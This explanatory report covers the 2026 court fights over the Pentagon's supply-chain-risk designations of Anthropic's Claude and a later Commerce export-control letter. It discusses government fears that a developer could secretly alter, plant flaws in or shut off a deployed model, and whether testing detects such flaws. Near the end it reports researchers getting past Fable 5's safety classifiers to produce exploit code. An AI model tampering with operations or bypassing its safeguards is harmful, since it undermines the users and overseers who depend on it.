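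The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies Anthropic had sued from enforcing Trump's ban and from issuing or keeping any instruction based on it. It also barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. The agencies had until 6 April to report on their compliance. Although the order affected much of the federal government, Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100.

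The order still allowed officials to do anything that would have been lawful on 27 February, before the posts, and did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or to stop moving to other developers. Judge Lin delayed the injunction for seven days, and on the seventh the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction remained in force through the spring and summer.

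### The fear of a sabotaged model

The government's best justification for the designation was that Anthropic might interfere with Claude. Michael made this case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the only analysis behind Hegseth's decision. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

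Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, explained in a declaration why the company could not do this. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company has no access to it and can't see what military users type, alter the model or turn it off. An installed model also does not change, although Michael had worried that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not dispute any of this.

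Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, no longer mentioned a shutdown during an operation. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version before delivering it. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they said at a hearing on 30 July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like physical hardware.

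This argument was more serious, because nobody can look through a model's weights and list everything it will do, and testers see only how it behaves in the situations they think to try. Judge Lin answered it mostly from the evidence. The Pentagon tested each Claude model on the kinds of tasks it planned to use the model for, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. The government also didn't claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found any tampering. And since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, it could decline to install a suspicious one.

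She added that the argument applied to every AI developer. The government conceded that Claude was technologically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was about trust. It considered a company that had questioned military uses of its product and publicly attacked the Pentagon's position more likely to tamper with a model than a company that had signed the contract.

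Judge Lin did not accept that inference. Anthropic had stated its objections openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which a saboteur would not be expected to do. Michael had written that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk because its contract terms would give it "an operational veto". On that reading, the secretary could designate any technology supplier that bargained hard. The judge held that the definition covers covert acts, not open disagreement about terms.

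Courts usually defer to the military's predictions about security, and an appeals court might defer more than Judge Lin did. That deference would help the government only with its fear about future models, which Michael had treated as secondary when Hegseth made his decision. It would not correct the memorandum's mistake about remote access.

### The evidence of retaliation

Judge Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August as a summary judgment, which a judge can give without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. She found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for all three acts, and that the government had not shown it would have done them anyway.

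Most of Judge Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown because the company was using the negotiations for its "own public relations". The two men in charge had also announced the punishment on social media before anyone made the findings that Section 3252 requires. She thought this made sense only as an attempt to make an example of the company.

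Some of this evidence is more ambiguous than the judge allowed. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took them to mean that the company had applied public pressure, partly because the private negotiations had been so polite. But both men could have been describing the contract dispute, since Trump complained in the same sentence about the terms of service and Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power" over operations.

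The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the any-lawful-use term without saying anything publicly. Judge Lin replied that, on the government's own account, Anthropic might poison a model whatever the contract said, so signing would not have saved it. That criticism of the sabotage argument is fair. But on 24 February Hegseth had told Amodei that signing would save him, which suggests that the refusal did matter to Hegseth and that he was not worried about sabotage, since signing would not prevent it.

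On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would have broken off the talks. Judge Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, because it was still pursuing a deal in private while punishing the company in public. Michael's emails are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They are weaker evidence that the Pentagon was punishing speech, because an official who cared only about the contract would also have kept negotiating.

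The government also relied on an internal memo that Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. The memo called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. It was unlikely to increase the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic, but the news site The Information published it on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, and nothing suggested that he had known about it before signing.

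On appeal, the government would probably cite *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which the Ninth Circuit ruled for the administration earlier in 2026. The court found that hostile remarks in talking points did not prove retaliation, because the president had security reasons for his executive order and would have issued it anyway. Judge Lin distinguished the case because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language into the orders themselves. She also found no security reason for measures this broad. That finding is strongest for the contractor boycott, which neither a refused contract clause nor a fear of tampering explains.

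At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no, to avoid ruling out an argument in a future case.

### No warning, and reasons written afterwards

Judge Lin also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment. The three acts damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and officials did not warn the company or let it respond first. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it did not see the reasons for the designation until after it sued.

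The government said that Anthropic could go to court or ask the Pentagon to reconsider afterwards. Judge Lin found nothing urgent enough to justify acting first, and Hegseth himself planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. If Anthropic had been warned, it could have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access in a letter. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon withhold sensitive information in some cases, but the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

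The record supporting the designation was thin. Hegseth announced the decision on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the papers on the Tuesday. Every supporting document dated from that Monday or Tuesday or from the lawsuit, except for a contractor's background report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

The Supreme Court allowed an official to start with a preference and gather reasons for it later in *Biden v. Texas* (2022), a case about border policy, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Judge Lin relied more on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Court said that agencies must give genuine reasons, not contrived ones. She concluded that the designation was arbitrary and capricious and that the evidence pointed to pretext.

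The contractor boycott required less analysis. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order it. They argued that he therefore could not have meant it literally, and that there was no final action for a court to review. Judge Lin answered that a cabinet secretary had issued the order in unqualified terms and with immediate effect. The Pentagon could also enforce it quietly by giving no further work to contractors that ignored it. Several law firms had already advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and in March the government had refused to agree to an injunction against the boycott.

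### The claim Anthropic lost, and the relief

Anthropic lost its argument that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Trump the power to tell every agency to stop using its products. It cited four procurement laws as examples. Judge Lin's reasons were that Anthropic had not sued under any of those laws, and that the Supreme Court has said a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She therefore did not rule that a government-wide ban is always unlawful. A future president who documented a reason and followed a fair procedure could try another ban and would avoid most of her objections.

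Her rulings also depended on what each agency had done. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids agencies to issue orders or sanctions that the law does not authorise. The agencies replied that they had been doing "internal IT housekeeping", but their repeated citations of Trump's post undercut that defence. Anthropic won this claim against the Pentagon, the Treasury, the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and four smaller agencies. It lost the claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, because they had taken only interim steps, but it still won against those five on free speech and due process. Four bodies that had done nothing, among them the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim.

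Judge Lin decided that Anthropic should receive a declaration that the acts were unlawful, an order cancelling Hegseth's boycott and designation, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact wording to a separate order. The government had asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon so it could give better reasons, and to leave the designation in force in the meantime. Courts sometimes do this when an agency has made only procedural mistakes, but she had found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition.

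The injunction was necessary because cancelling Hegseth's acts would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's instructions. Trump was not a defendant, so the court could restrain only the agencies that would follow those instructions. As in March, the agencies remained free to end their contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons. Judge Lin refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because the government had complied with the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

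### What the dispute cost Anthropic

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He thought the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions", depending on how many customers interpreted them in the broadest way. Most of the feared loss would therefore come from companies dropping Claude to protect their own government business. Rao expected revenue from defence contractors and similar clients to fall by 50 to 100 per cent.

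These were a plaintiff's forecasts, and they assumed that the measures would stay in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described smaller losses that had already occurred in the first weeks. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that contractors had no guidance on what to do about products that had already involved Claude in some way.

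The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept rising. Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. That is reasonable, but it also means nobody knows how accurate Rao's forecast was, since the boycott operated for less than five weeks.

Some parts of the government were soon interested in Anthropic again. On 7 April the company announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Judge Lin cited these contacts as evidence that officials did not really consider Anthropic a threat. They may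 be weaker evidence of what Hegseth believed in early March, since different officials were involved and Mythos had given them a new reason to talk to the company.

However, the Pentagon announced in mid-June that it had taken at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and Hegseth posted that he had kicked the company out "forever" (Fortune, 2026). Michael had said in May that the department would "never again" depend on a single model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The injunction allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers, so Anthropic could lose much of the work it had been fighting over even if it won in court.

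Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal the August judgment. Both sides had already agreed to pause the Ninth Circuit appeal over the March injunction until the appeals court in Washington ruled on the parallel exclusion under FASCSA. That court has since upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked all its active judges to rehear the case. Judge Lin's ruling therefore protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and its contractors' private use of Claude, more securely than it protects sales to the Pentagon.

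Anthropic had to tell investors about the dispute in its share prospectus, which became public on 26 October. In an earlier version, seen by Reuters and described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation. Reuters reported no estimate of what they had cost so far. The wording is much weaker than Rao's figure of billions, but lawyers write such warnings cautiously, so it does not show that the losses were small. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning in the public version that customers might delay buying from Anthropic or go elsewhere however the lawsuits end.

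## The second designation, under the 2018 supply chain law, and the appeals court that upheld it

Hegseth's determination of 3 March rested on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Judge Lin in San Francisco later cancelled the designation under Section 3252. She could not review the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), because Congress assigned those challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on 25 September. The exclusion remains in force and keeps Claude out of Pentagon work whatever happens to the San Francisco judgment.

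### How an agency excludes a supplier

Congress passed FASCSA after banning the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE by name. It wanted agencies to have a standing procedure so that it would not need to pass a new law for each dangerous supplier. Hegseth relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 ("section 4713"), which lets the head of an agency keep a supplier out of that agency's information technology. According to the D.C. Circuit, the agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The power does not extend to other agencies or to a contractor's private business.

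Normally the agency head must first warn the supplier and give it 30 days to respond. The agency head must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because it would reduce a supply chain risk, and that no milder step would reasonably suffice, and must specify which kinds of purchasing decision the finding covers.

If the agency head decides that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he can exclude the supplier before warning it. He must then give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent problem.

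The supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may review the exclusion. There is no trial, and three appeals judges decide the case mainly from the record the agency compiled. Their interpretation of section 4713 governs later cases from every agency unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

Agencies had little experience with the act before 2026. In September 2025 the director of national intelligence used a related power under it against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more typically applies the supply chain risk label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments.

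The case against Anthropic depended on how FASCSA defines a supply chain risk. The definition covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must act "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's use or the information on it. Anthropic had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow, and the judges disagreed about whether an open refusal can count as manipulation.

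### From the notice to the ruling

Hegseth used the urgent route. On 3 March he determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" in Pentagon systems, and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued the 180-day removal order, which the appeals court dated to 6 March. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

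Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March and asked two days later for a stay, an order suspending the exclusion while the case continued. It cited the contracts it stood to lose and pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

The D.C. Circuit refused the stay on 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the conflict. The judges did not decide who was right about the law. They wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, and they expedited the case.

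Judge Lin had already blocked the other measures by then. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, explained that under the two courts' orders, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

Both sides argued the case on 19 May before Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Henderson, a George H.W. Bush appointee, said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". She later dissented over whether the statute requires malice.

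The Pentagon had meanwhile reconsidered its determination and left the exclusion in place. Anthropic told the court on 4 June that it had received the decision. On 24 June, the court combined the company's second petition with its first and asked for another round of written argument. Miller (2026) reports in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* that, after Judge Lin's August judgment, Anthropic argued that her ruling should carry weight in the appeal, and the administration urged the court to reject that argument.

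Outsiders filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government through one of its senior fellows, arguing that a vendor that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The majority read the statute in much the same way.

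### The majority's view of the facts

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. He began by describing how Anthropic makes Claude. The company blocks the model from certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of broad principles. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said these include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance" and respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

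A military customer has some reason to worry about a model like Claude that applies general principles, because it may refuse a task that isn't on any list of forbidden tasks an officer could check in advance. The majority relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests and on the dispute over the overseas operation. It concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors.

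Michael's mistake about remote access had hurt the government's case in San Francisco, but it mattered much less under this reasoning. A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening, and Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude.

There was less evidence that this would happen in military use, since the best-documented refusals came from a civilian agency. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, writes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the decision involved national security. The majority did not ask whether it would have reached the same conclusion itself.

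The Pentagon's demand was also an imperfect match for this risk, because signing the any-lawful-use term would have averted the designation without changing what Claude had learned in training. The government could answer that signing would have obliged the company to fix unwanted refusals, whereas a company that kept its two exceptions could say that some refusals were intended under the contract. That is a reasonable argument about contract performance, but it is less obviously about supply chain security.

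### "Manipulate" and "deny"

Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the definition at hostile states and "other bad actors", and that an American company with no ties to a foreign adversary fell outside it. The majority held that the definition requires neither a bad motive nor secrecy, and wrote that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these readings, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to behave in a certain way, and denies the Pentagon a use when the model refuses.

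The statute's wording gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "extract data" or "manipulate". If every verb in the list already implied malice, Congress would not have needed the adverb. The statute also refers to "any person", which includes Americans.

But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. Judges often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific ones before it, so a judge could read the phrase as limited to acts like sabotage. The words "any person" don't resolve the dispute either, because they concern who can create a supply chain risk, and the dispute was about which acts create one.

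The words "so as to" are also ambiguous, because they can describe either a purpose or merely a result. If they describe a purpose, the government has to show that the supplier wanted to deny or disrupt the use of the product. The law might still cover Anthropic under that reading, since the company openly wanted to prevent two uses of Claude. Anthropic would have to argue that preventing a use by agreement differs from interfering with a product the customer already has.

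### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation and looked at the law's history, but reached the opposite conclusion. In her view, Congress wrote FASCSA to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Her historical point, as Constantin (2026) summarised it in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, was that Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

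She also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. If a contractor is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable, she wrote, then under the majority's "sterilized definition" it poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. This is an awkward result for a statute about security threats, because a supplier that states its limits in advance and means to enforce them would qualify as a supply chain risk more easily than one that hides its intentions.

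Henderson thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether Hegseth had retaliated against Anthropic. The judges therefore split 2–1 over the meaning of FASCSA. The two judges in the majority rejected Judge Lin's view that the Pentagon was punishing speech, and Henderson did not rule on it.

The historical argument is also limited, because legislators who worry about Russian antivirus software may still write a law that covers other things, and judges usually apply the words that Congress enacted. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) favours looking at the history but accepts that it does not decide a case on its own. The history is most useful when a word has more than one natural meaning. "Manipulate" is such a word, since it can mean innocently handling something, such as clay or a spreadsheet, or dishonestly influencing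 a witness or an election.

### A cloud company with one forbidden use

A hypothetical example makes the practical difference between the two readings easier to see. Brackwater, a cloud provider, rents computing power to the army. Its published terms, which are the same for every customer, forbid using its servers to identify people in crowds by their faces. The army wants to do this at the gates of its overseas bases, where it can do so lawfully.

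If Brackwater's software detects such jobs and stops them, the company is a supply chain risk under the majority's definitions, because it controls how its servers operate and declines to allow a use. Its reasons don't matter, nor does it matter that the army read the terms before signing. Under Henderson's reading, Brackwater is not a risk, because it has deceived nobody and is not trying to subvert anything. Both Henderson and the majority would apply the statute if a Brackwater engineer who opposed the war secretly slowed down the army's work.

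If the restriction instead exists only on paper and Brackwater cannot see what the army runs, it is hard to say that the company manipulates anything, even on the majority's definitions. But Henderson thought the majority's rule would cover a company that is willing and able to enforce its terms. Brackwater would be such a company if it were willing to close the army's account over a breach, since a cloud provider can usually close a customer's account.

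The majority's reading makes sense from the point of view of the soldiers at the gate. If the system stops working while they are searching a crowd for a bomber, they are in the same danger whether Brackwater acted from malice or principle. A commander planning an operation has to consider both possibilities.

This reading is too broad because nearly every software supplier controls its product in some way that a customer might dislike. A supplier also disallows a use when it disables a program after a subscription lapses or limits the number of users. The definition would therefore exclude almost no suppliers, and the limits on which companies could be designated would have to come mostly from the other requirements of section 4713.

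Those requirements could protect Brackwater if judges enforced them strictly. The army could buy crowd surveillance from another provider and keep Brackwater for payroll, or negotiate a clause requiring 90 days' notice before the company suspended an account. An official who wanted to exclude Brackwater altogether would have to state in writing that such measures were not reasonably available. But the company would have little protection if the court deferred heavily to the official on that finding too.

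Under Henderson's reading, the army keeps its ordinary powers as a customer. It could decline to renew Brackwater's contract and bar suppliers in new contracts from building army systems on Brackwater's servers. This would be slower than a single order, particularly if many contractors' products already used those servers. But the army could stop buying from an honest supplier without declaring it a danger to national security.

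### Notice after the decision

The majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and given it a fair opportunity to contest them. The notice arrived one day after the determination. But Anthropic waited about three months for the decision on reconsideration, and the exclusion remained in effect while it waited.

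Judge Lin had found nothing urgent enough to justify acting without warning. The two rulings conflict less on this point than they appear to, because FASCSA contains an explicit exception for urgent cases, and because she was also reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors. Still, both courts had to consider that Hegseth's department gave itself 180 days to remove the product even though he said the matter could not wait.

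The government can partly explain this. Removing Claude overnight during a war would have disrupted the operations the exclusion was supposed to protect, while an immediate exclusion stopped contractors from building the model into anything new. That justifies a gradual removal, but it does not really explain why the Pentagon could not have sent Anthropic its reasons in early March and waited 30 days for a reply, since it would have been using Claude then anyway.

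A reply before the decision might also have been more useful than one after it. By the time the Pentagon reconsidered, it was defending the determination in court and had begun moving to other suppliers, so officials had strong reasons not to change their minds.

### A refused term or public criticism

Anthropic lost its First Amendment claim only on causation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and tried to expand the relationship. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for safeguards on AI-powered weapons in democracies. The Pentagon kept negotiating after that, and made the designation only when Anthropic refused its final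 demand.

The January article is good evidence for the government. It was public and covered the same subject as one of the disputed clauses, so an official who wanted to silence Anthropic on military AI would have had a reason to act then, but officials did not punish the company for it.

The majority also gave little weight to the language of Hegseth's post of 27 February. Katsas wrote that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. He also thought the post was about the contract, because Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct a "textbook case" of how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated the demand for access for all lawful purposes. Judge Lin read the same post as an attack on the company's public stance, and its wording supports either reading.

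A more important weakness is that the timeline does not rule out an effect from the public criticism in late February. It shows only that Anthropic's earlier advocacy was not enough to make the Pentagon act. A department might tolerate a supplier's essays, end the relationship over a refused contract clause, and then go further by imposing a security designation because the supplier had embarrassed it in public. Michael's complaint about the company's hostility in the press is Anthropic's best evidence that this happened.

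Katsas concluded that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contractual relationship that it saw as a security risk. Anthropic had never claimed that it did. The company objected to also being formally excluded, which prevents other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. However, the exclusion is much more closely related to the clause Anthropic refused than Hegseth's boycott was, because it covers only work for the department that wanted the clause.

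### How both rulings can stand

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit were considering the same quarrel and largely the same officials, but they were not reviewing the same decision. The main differences are these:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Federal ban, contractor boycott and Section 3252 designation | Exclusion from Pentagon work under FASCSA |
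| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list of harmful acts | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Main risk considered | Covert tampering by Anthropic | Refusals resulting from Claude's restrictions |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Cause of the measures | Speech was a substantial motive | Refusal of a contract term |

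Congress wrote the two definitions eight years apart. Section 3252 uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", which both suggest hostility, so a judge can require hostile conduct under that section without requiring it under FASCSA. The definitions also affected which facts mattered. Judge Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a model and found hardly any. The majority in Washington needed evidence only that the company controls what Claude will do, which Anthropic says on its website.

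Both courts could be right on these points, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth announced both designations in one post and signed the papers on the same day, relying on the same memorandum. He could in theory have used one statute to punish speech and the other for security, but nobody has suggested that he did. Judge Lin was reviewing wider measures under a different burden of proof, which explains some of the disagreement. But she found that the Section 3252 designation was itself retaliatory, and its effects within the Pentagon are similar to those of the FASCSA exclusion.

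Neither court has to follow the other. Appeals from Judge Lin's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit, which may find the Washington ruling persuasive but can disagree with it. Only the Supreme Court could issue a ruling that binds both.

The combined result favors the government within the Pentagon and Anthropic elsewhere. The FASCSA designation alone keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts, so the cancellation of the Section 3252 designation gives the company little new military business.

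Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that companies consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for half its business has to prove that none of it enters the other half, and some will find it cheaper to choose another model. Anthropic could therefore lose private customers because of the exclusion, even though Judge Lin struck down the boycott.

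Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the court's broad reading of FASCSA could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can treat a contractor's position on a clause as a security risk. The majority did not hold that the Pentagon may punish a contractor for speaking, but a contractor that had argued about the clause in public would have to prove that officials acted because of that argument.

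### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon moved classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September its chief technology officer said that it had moved about 90 per cent of this work and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Constantin reported. The order's 180 days, counted from 6 March, ended on 2 September, so the last part of the removal apparently missed the deadline.

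The government still defended the exclusion in September. It was concerned that Anthropic controls what Claude will and won't do, and would not give up its two contractual exceptions. Neither fact had changed since March. Moving to other models reduces the danger that Claude will refuse a task during an operation, but if the exclusion were lifted, a contractor could still build Claude into a new system.

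The Pentagon's success in replacing Claude also weakens one part of its case. If it could move nine-tenths of its classified work in about six months, ordinary purchasing decisions might have dealt with most of the risk. Officials could reply that the exclusion helped cause the change, because every office then had a deadline and contractors had been told not to rely on the model. The figures don't show how much of the work would have moved without it.

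A victory would now be worth less to Anthropic than it would have been in March, because the department has spent months adapting its systems to competitors' models. The company would mainly regain the right to compete for new work and be rid of a designation that other customers may notice.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its decision, or the full court to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a full-court rehearing, known as rehearing en banc. Courts grant few such requests, and usually only when a decision conflicts with earlier rulings or raises an issue of exceptional importance.

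Anthropic said its case met both conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own decisions and Judge Lin's judgment. The ruling does conflict with Judge Lin's judgment, but that conflict carries the least weight because an appeals court does not have to follow a trial judge in another part of the country.

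"Virtually unchecked" is somewhat exaggerated, because the secretary still has to make the written findings, section 4713 covers only information technology, and a company can win if it proves retaliation. But Anthropic is right that the majority removed the limit that would have protected most ordinary suppliers. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

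In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on, and the judges need not vote the same way in a dispute about military technology. The split over the statute probably helps Anthropic more than those cases do, because the full court could accept Henderson's reading without deciding whether Hegseth had retaliated.

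The request was still pending in late November. If the judges grant it, they will normally cancel the panel's judgment while they consider the case. Anthropic would still be shut out of Pentagon work until it won, unless the court also granted the stay that the panel refused in April.

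## The export control letter that took two AI models offline

The Pentagon's measures affected government work and the companies that do it, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a power that extended to Anthropic's ordinary customers. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. Commerce lifted the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

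### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than any other. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. The classifiers also blocked many harmless requests. Without the safeguards, the public would have had a very good hacking tool, so officials had reason to worry about any way around them.

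Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. The models were still up when Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according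 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost Fable at about 10 p.m. The letter took effect immediately, although some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as its deadline.

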